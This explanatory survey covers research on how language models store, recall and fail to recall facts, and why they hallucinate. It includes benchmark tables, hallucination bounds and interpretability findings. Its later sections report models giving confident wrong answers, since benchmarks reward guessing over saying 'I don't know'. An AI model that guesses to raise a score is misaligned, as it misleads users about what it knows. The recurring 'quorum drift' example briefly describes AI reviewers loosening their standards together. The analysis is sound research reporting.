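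This explains why their 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of its 320,000 biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, it had roughly nine times the capacity it needed to store them, but using that capacity for web text lowered the loss more. This also explains why a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies until the researchers deleted half of them. They kept the total amount of biographical text the same, so each remaining person appeared twice as often, and the model recalled 37 percent of the original set. When they deleted only three eighths, it again recalled almost nothing.

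Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points, so the effect isn't limited to isolated facts.

### Repeated and spread exposures

Xu and colleagues also used their search index to compare repeating a text with varying it. They trained two versions of the model on 3.8 million web pages, with 16 training examples per page. One version used two queries per page, eight times each, and the other used 16 different queries once each. They then tested both versions on queries that were in neither training set.

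Before this training, the model ranked the right page first for 12.0 percent of the new queries. Repeating two queries raised this to 18.6 percent, and using 16 different ones raised it to 30.6 percent. Most of the advantage came from new queries that resembled one of the 16. For queries that resembled none of them, accuracy was still about twice as high, at 14.0 percent against 6.8.

Too much repetition can even make a model worse at handling new queries. When Xu and colleagues increased the exposures to each query-page pair from 2 to 16 without adding new queries, the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 20.5 to 67.4 percent on the queries it had trained on. On new queries it fell from 17.9 to 14.5 percent, almost back to where it had started. A test that used only the training queries would have missed this decline. However, producing the code for a page is simpler than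 explaining an idea, and all the pages in the first comparison were popular enough to have at least 16 queries.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares repetition and variety in training on ordinary facts, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some models trained repeatedly on the same sentence, while others trained on restatements, questions with answers, and implications of the fact. Accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. The models trained on repetition often gave answers that were roughly but not exactly right, especially when they had to apply the fact or combine it with another.

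The closest evidence for explanations, which contain more than one fact, comes from *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 36 documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) that were too recent for its models to have seen. A language model paraphrased each document and also explained it in a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The researchers inserted these texts into further training and kept the number of tokens about each document the same in every condition. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in the version of the experiment closest to normal pretraining.

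| Text about each document | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The same, plus new explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases did about as well as exact copies. New explanations did better, even on facts that the original stated outright and even when the model never saw the original in this training. The new explanations also contained the test phrases less often than the original did, so they didn't do better just by including the answers. The model that saw only new explanations was worse at completing sentences from the document, as one would expect if it had learned the content more than the wording.

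The advantage grew with model size, and models with 1 billion parameters hardly benefited. The improvements were modest, but this experiment lasted only 100 training steps. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern with explanations written by people, although they tried only two documents.

Paraphrases add little here, yet rewording made a large difference to Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement between earlier studies to batch size, the amount of text the model processes in each step. In small batches, repeating a document helped for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and its results got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. In large batches, the other text helps prevent overfitting, so paraphrases help less. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of about 49,000 tokens, while Chang and colleagues, who found little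 lasting difference between copies and paraphrases, used about 4 million. The first team also tested the model with questions, while the second measured the probability of a phrase, so batch size is probably only part of the explanation.

The largest K2-Horizon model used batches of 34 million tokens. If the pattern holds at that size, changing a few words in the definition of quorum drift would do little, but a new explanation could still help.

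### Twenty copies and twenty explanations

Two hypothetical corpora both contain harrowgate's post about quorum drift. The first also contains the twenty pages that copy its definition. The second instead contains twenty explanations by people who thought about the idea and described it in their own words.

If a model retains anything from the first corpus, it will probably retain the one definition word for word. The point about agreement always comes at the end, after the same words, so the model may connect it mainly to those words, as it connected Anya's employer to the sentences before it. It can still recall the point by reciting the definition from the beginning. But to answer directly whether quorum drift is a reason to doubt a unanimous vote, it would need a connection between the term and the point about agreement. Naming the idea from a description is harder still, because that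 reverses the order of the definition.

In the second corpus, the words around the term keep changing, so the model is more likely to connect each part of the idea to the term itself. The term would also appear in questions, examples and arguments, which should make the idea easier for the model to use when someone asks about it in a new way.

Variety has a downside if the explanations have little in common. The model sees a point twenty times if all twenty explanations make it, but only once if a single writer does. In the search experiment, all 16 queries led to the same page, so every exposure taught the model the same answer. Twenty explanations would similarly reinforce the central idea, that the reviewers' standards loosen together, because nearly every writer would mention it. They would do much less to teach a subtle consequence that only one writer noticed.

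The model might also learn nothing lasting from either corpus, because varied wording may not make up for how far apart the twenty-one pages are. The second corpus has a practical advantage because full explanations usually mention the term several times, so each page could provide more than one exposure.

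## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

A model that gets a closed-book question wrong may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. The model that could complete the invented biographies but rarely answer questions about them had the second problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in commercial models, using real facts. They call storing a fact "encoding" and producing it in answer to a question "recall".

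### One fact and ten questions

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. A language model chose the facts, wrote the questions, and searched the web to remove questions with more than one right answer. One fact comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In the first, the model has to continue the opening of the page, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. The second uses much the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name, because a model trained as an assistant may not continue a text in the expected way. Both resemble what the model presumably read in pretraining, which makes the name as easy as possible to produce.

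Four more questions, asked without the page, test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians from Friends Again, once in the page's language and once more casually. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with those musicians. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It counts as encoding the fact if it passes either encoding test, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions asked without the page. For example, a model encodes the fact without knowing it if it completes the page with Paterson's name seven times out of eight and always gets the direct questions right, but names the band in only three of eight answers to one reverse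 question.

The researchers then repeat the four questions with thinking, meaning that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. They always run the encoding tests without thinking, so that a model can't pass by working out the answer. They use the results to sort each fact into one of five knowledge profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models.

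| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

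Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98 and 95 percent of the facts, respectively. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 and 34 percent even though they had encoded them. With thinking, these figures fell to 11 and 12 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 percent, but recall failures rose because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

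The definitions account for part of this gap. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds once out of two tries, but as knowing it only if it succeeds four times out of four. Among the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent, both reverse questions for 74 percent, and all four for about 65 percent. If only the direct questions had counted, its recall failures without thinking would have been about half as common. GPT-5 would still have failed to reliably produce about one encoded fact in six when asked in the same direction as the page.

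Wording the questions casually made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is consistent with the finding that varied wording in training matters so much. Both versions of a question give the same name and leave out the rest of the page, so a model that can recall the answer from the name should be able to answer either.

### Popular and rare pages

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the encoded rare ones.

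Out of 100 facts from rare pages, Gemini 3 Pro recalls about 60, has stored another 35 that it can't produce directly, and is missing only 5 or 6. Missing knowledge therefore explains about one in seven of its failures on these facts. Small models are different. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, for example, encoded far fewer rare facts than popular ones.

Thinking helped most where recall was worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, and less than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already stored.

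The Gemma 3 models had no such training, and the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. The larger ones then produced at least one right answer more often, but were consistently right less often.

### The reversal curse

The reverse questions go back to *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and the description in the same order.

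When a question kept the order used in training, the largest model answered 50 percent correctly for facts that had been given name first and 96.7 percent for facts that had been given description first. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0 and 0.1 percent, respectively. After learning that Barrington directed the film, the model was no more likely to give her name as its director than any other name in the set.

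GPT-4 showed a milder version of this failure with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not answer who her son is.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact when the sentence is in its prompt, so logic is not the problem. Berglund and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction causes the failure, because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not train the model to predict A from B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with a controlled experiment in which forward and reverse accuracy became almost equal once the training data contained both orders. Facts about popular subjects usually appear in both orders somewhere on the web, but facts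 about rare ones may not.

All twenty-one pages on quorum drift give the term before the definition. A model trained on them could explain the term to someone who already knows it, but never mention it to someone who needs it, such as a manager who notices that her AI reviewers are all becoming more lenient and asks whether there is a name for this.

### What multiple choice can show

On WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, which offer four options, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from Paterson to the band should fail whatever the format. In their view, a model that shows the curse has the link but can't use it to produce the answer.

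An earlier experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six open models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. When the name had come before the description in training, the models produced the name from the description at most 4 percent of the time, but picked it from four options 65 to 78 percent of the time. When the description had come first, they produced the name at least 85 percent of the time, but picked it from the options no more often than chance, or only slightly more often.

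When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of these facts started with a name. This explains both results, because the options supply names and the model can recall what it knows about each one until a description matches. For Paterson, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can get from Love and Money to Paterson can pick the right band even if it has no link from Paterson to Love and Money. Thinking might close the gap in a similar way, if the model lists candidates and checks each one.

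*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internal states of models in which training to fill in hidden parts of sentences had reduced the reversal curse. Reverse accuracy fell to zero if the model never had to predict the first name in the sentence. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. The models were small, and the tests could only have found fairly simple relationships between the two states.

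So success on multiple choice is good evidence that a model has stored a fact in some form, but weak evidence that it has the link needed to answer the open question. For a concept, even the evidence of storage is doubtful, because the options may give the answer away. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions of dictionary words and asked for the words. When they replaced the right option with another word that roughly fitted the definition, models chose the replacement in 29 to 41 percent of English cases. Someone who has never heard of quorum drift might likewise pick it from a list because it contains the word "drift".

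### Giving the model a hint

A hint is a stricter test because the model still has to produce the answer. Xia and colleagues collected the English words that each model had failed to name in 21 attempts. These made up 15 to 29 percent of the list, depending on the model. In another 20 attempts without help, the models named 11 percent of these words. With the first letter as a hint, they named 62 percent. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism", but answered correctly in all 20 attempts when the prompt included the first letter, u.

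The model may be remembering the word, or it may be searching the words that start with u for one that fits. Xia and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations, though in English the models preferred the right word to others that fitted the definition equally well. Giving the first letter also recovered only 2 percent of answers on 300 questions that were not about words, some of them arithmetic.

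Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, had more success with facts. They began the model's answer with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers longer than one token. A first token can be a whole first name, so it reveals more than a letter does. The hint worked about two thirds of the time when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, and less than a third of the time when the token had ranked below the top thousand, so many of the recovered answers were near misses.

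### How thinking helps recall

Thinking can help language models recall simple facts. It isn't obvious why, since remembering where a band played its first concert, for example, leaves nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of mostly simple factual questions, with thinking on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, even in 100 samples, so thinking produced some correct answers that 100 attempts without it had missed.

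Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The model does more computation with each extra token, and this apparently helps even when the tokens mean nothing. The benefit shrank past about 2,000 tokens of filler, at least on the first set, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

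The rest of the benefit of thinking seems to come from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the others to the model with thinking off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length, and the model now named the right king.

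The model can also invent the related facts. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different answers to the same question. Thinly covered concepts are at particular risk because the model is less likely to know the facts related to them.

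Training can improve this kind of recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded a model with 20 billion parameters for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, it rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, perhaps because a model of that size has stored few of the answers.

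Other training can make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on a specialist subject cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 65 to 44 percent, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The trivia and multiple-choice tests covered different facts, so this is weaker evidence than WikiProfile's, but it suggests that a model can still store facts it has become unable to recall.

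### Are rare facts missing or out of reach?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored most rare facts but can't recall them. Earlier studies mostly took poor answers about rare subjects as a sign that models had not stored the facts. But Kandpal and colleagues recorded only what models produced, as did Smith and colleagues, whose curve gives very low scores on very rare topics. Neither test can distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it can't recall.

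Both views can be right, because "rare" means different things in these studies. Even the least viewed pages in WikiProfile are Wikipedia pages, which developers are especially likely to include in pretraining. The researchers also chose facts that they expected models to have encoded. We can therefore infer little from Gemini 3 Pro's 94.5 percent about a term with one forum post and twenty copies of a single sentence. Encoding failures could be far more common for such terms.

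Researchers also have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has encoded a fact. A model might pass a test by guessing the missing name from the text before it, or fail because it stored the fact in a form that neither test brings out. Guessing is a greater risk with concepts. Nothing about the band Love and Money implies that its bassist was called Bobby Paterson, but a model that reads most of a post about quorum drift could probably write a decent definition without having seen one before.

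If a model never stored the definition of quorum drift, thinking can't recover it. Thinking may even do harm, because the model could combine the meanings of "quorum" and "drift" into a fluent but wrong definition about too few systems taking part. Possible remedies are supplying the text through search, training a larger model, or including the definition more often in the training data.

If the model did store the definition, a user may be able to draw it out by adding context, such as a mention of AI systems that review one another's work. Letting the model think before it answers may also help. Calderon and colleagues suggest that developers could improve recall in post-training, but the biography experiments suggest that this may not be enough for a concept explained in only one wording. For quorum drift, new explanations that vary the wording, and sometimes describe the problem before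 naming it, would give the model more chances to store the idea and more ways to recall it.

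## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

A model that never stored the definition of quorum drift, or can't recall it, could say that it doesn't know the term, but models often make something up instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

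A hallucination is a plausible but false statement given as fact. Pretraining creates a tendency to hallucinate even when the training text contains no errors, and post-training often fails to remove it.

### Estimating what the corpus lacks

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gives a group of statements too little probability overall, raising that probability lowers the loss, so training tends to raise it.

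Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Fifty famous people appear ten times each, 125 people appear twice, and 250 people appear once. The missing mass is the chance that another sentence from the same source gives a birthday the corpus lacks.

We can estimate the missing mass without knowing anything about the missing people. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, is the number of facts that appear exactly once (the singletons) divided by the total number of observations. Here that is 250 / 1,000, so about a quarter of future sentences should give a new birthday.

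This works because a sentence picked at random from the 1,000 has a one-in-four chance of being one of the 250 singletons, whose birthdays appear in none of the other 999 sentences. The next sentence collected has almost the same chance of containing a new birthday, though it is compared with 1,000 earlier sentences instead of 999. The estimate divides by the number of sentences, not people. Singletons are 59 percent of the 425 people in the corpus but account for only a quarter of its sentences.

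A model calibrated to this text would have to produce new birthdays about a quarter of the time too. It can't know them, and for each person it hasn't read about, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so almost all of its new birthdays would be wrong.

### A lower limit on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this argument into a theorem. With a probability of at least 99 percent, a model trained on n documents satisfies

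hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The singleton share is the Good-Turing estimate, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from calibrated. The last two terms account for chance. For the birthday corpus, 7/√1,000 is 0.22, which cancels nearly all of the 0.25. With 100 million sentences, that term would be 0.0007.

The third term is a bigger obstacle for birthdays. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing however large the corpus is. Kalai and Vempala had more detailed facts in mind, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Changing any detail produces another falsehood, so falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the term is close to zero. If half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should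 be wrong in about half of the lunch stories it generates.

The theorem assumes that the training text is entirely true, that each document states at most one fact, and that the world doesn't change. It also assumes that, given the training data, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true, although a weaker version of the theorem relaxes this. The model in the theorem generates text without a prompt rather than answering questions.

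Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compared generating true statements with recognising them. Take a test set that is half true statements and half random falsehoods, and let the model accept a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. Then

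error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / E) − miscalibration

If the model accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. If it rejects many true statements, calibration requires it to give a corresponding amount of probability to statements below that threshold. Few of those statements are true, so most of this probability goes to falsehoods. Errors in classifying statements therefore lead to errors in generating them. When the facts follow no pattern and the model has never seen them, it misclassifies close to half of the test set, and nearly everything it generates about them is false.

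For questions with arbitrary answers, the result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are singletons, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 2/E is only 0.005, so this version of the bound applies to them. If a quarter of 100 million examples are singletons, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 23 percent of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error rate comes close to s, so the bound can't be much higher.

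Including "I don't know" in the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the bound already allows for it. The extension assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training data consists of exactly the kind of questions and answers that users will ask for, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect real error rates to be higher.

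Under these assumptions, a perfect learner would remember every singleton, meaning a fact that appears once in the training data. The bound uses singletons only to estimate how many facts never appeared at all. The experiments on exposures showed that real models also fail to store many singletons, which is another reason to expect more errors than the bound requires. Facts missing from the training data also can't explain the references that small models invent, since most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause.

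### Giving up calibration

A model might hope to escape the bound by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that this helps only if the model stops producing new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that aren't in its training data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

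K is the largest number of statements that can be true, and U is the number of statements missing from the training data. Suppose U is a million times K and we want 99 percent certainty, so δ is 0.01. The bracket is then 0.9999, and almost everything new the model generates is false. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false because false statements far outnumber true ones. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking true ones.

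One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows, which left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination. The new bound does not depend on corpus size, so more data helps only if it makes the model produce fewer statements that are not in the corpus.

Das and Srivastava trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then asked people and language models whether each new text could be a review. The more often a model produced new text, the more often it failed this test. This is weak evidence about factual errors in large models, because the test measured whether the text resembled a review, not whether it was true.

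### What follows from a definition

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails for statements that follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 572 < 120,523. A model that has never seen this inequality can still get it right by learning to compare numbers. Their bound covers only arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from its training data.

Much of a concept is not arbitrary in this sense. A model that has the definition of quorum drift could apply it to cases that no document describes, such as the code reviewers who rejected fewer changes in June than in January. It could also infer why adding a fourth reviewer with the same weakness wouldn't help much.

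The connection between the term and its definition is arbitrary, however. A model cannot infer from the meanings of "quorum" and "drift" that together they refer to AI reviewers becoming lenient, just as it cannot infer from the letters PGGB what they stand for. Without the definition, it also has to guess at the many things it could otherwise have worked out.

The statistical argument explains why a model might invent a definition, but it doesn't imply that the model must misapply a definition it has stored. The model may still do so for other reasons. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten attempts, although counting letters follows a rule. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word while thinking, gets it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to models processing text as tokens instead of letters, not to a lack of data.

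### How tests reward guessing

The bounds apply to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

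Developers have an incentive to keep a model from abstaining too often. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, while one that abstains gets nothing. Over thousands of questions, guessing raises the score, and developers use such scores to choose between training methods and models.

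Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini. But it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer mistakes.

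Taking away points for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. The threshold rises to 75 percent with a penalty of 3 and 90 percent with a penalty of 9. Some school exams have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to existing benchmarks and stating them in each question, so that a model can adjust to the penalty.

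In one experiment, each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the average score per question, with and without this check.

| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
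| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowers every score under ordinary marking but raises every score when wrong answers lose a point. With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent of all questions, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

In these runs, the questions did not mention the penalty. When questions did mention it, the models abstained more and scored better even without the check. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models were still overconfident. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

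This supports the claim that ordinary marking discourages a useful change. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmark scores. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under different marking schemes. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, a model's expected score is still higher if it guesses than if it says it doesn't know.

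Post-training can also encourage guessing if it trains a model on answers the model has no way of knowing, because the model may learn to answer whether or not it knows. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and others in which further training on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it. *Knowing but Not Saying* reports a related problem, in which training on a specialist subject made a model worse at open trivia questions. Adding a few questions and answers about quorum drift in post-training could therefore teach a model the term but also make it more likely to invent definitions of other terms.

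### How often models guess

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because studies divide wrong answers by different totals. The SimpleQA scores in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues are enough to calculate several of these rates for the same models. With ordinary questions and no check, the approximate results were as follows.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
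|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest hallucination rate if we divide by all questions or by attempted questions, but the highest if we divide by the questions it didn't answer correctly (the last column), because it almost never abstained on those. This last rate is the most relevant to thinly covered concepts, since it measures what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer. The other two rates matter more to a user who only asks about well-known facts.

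These models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. For spring 2026, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on another factuality benchmark, AA-Omniscience: 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These are probably percentages of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, as in the last column above. They can't be percentages of all questions, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57 percent correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37 percent of all questions incorrectly and abstained on about 6 percent. The site is a secondary source, and the two benchmarks use different questions, so these figures don't establish whether guessing has become rarer. They do suggest that models with similar knowledge can differ a great deal in how often they abstain.

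### Recognising a name

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its internal state distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this distinction in the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

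They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four kinds of subject, one direction was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. For example, the "known" direction was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" direction was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

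These directions also affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smallest Gemma 2 assistant, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects and could even decline a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, though on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

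The directions came from the pretrained model but also worked in the assistant. Post-training apparently connected an existing signal to the new behaviour of declining to answer.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, declining to answer seems to be the default. Internal features that lead to answers such as "I can't answer that" are active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

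The same mechanism can produce a hallucination when researchers don't intervene. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The features for a familiar name were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and weakening them enough made the model decline. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined straight away. Recognising Karpathy's name had suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity to have an effect.

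A model can learn to recognize a name long before it has reliable knowledge about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names, with 42 of each in four categories, including athletes and cities. A simple measure of each model's internal activity, taken before the model began its answer, ranked famous names as more familiar than invented ones in at least 95 percent of pairs. This held even for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

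The same small model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the models with 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters described 2, 10 and 19 correctly every time. The strict marking counted some cut-off answers as wrong, but under more lenient marking the smallest model still described only 6 athletes correctly, compared with 33 for the largest. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements.

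Brzezinka also found only two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers, even though two thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented. A signal that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names therefore doesn't make a model decline to answer unless training connects that signal to declining. This may partly explain why, in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often declined to describe little-known people while others always wrote a confident biography.

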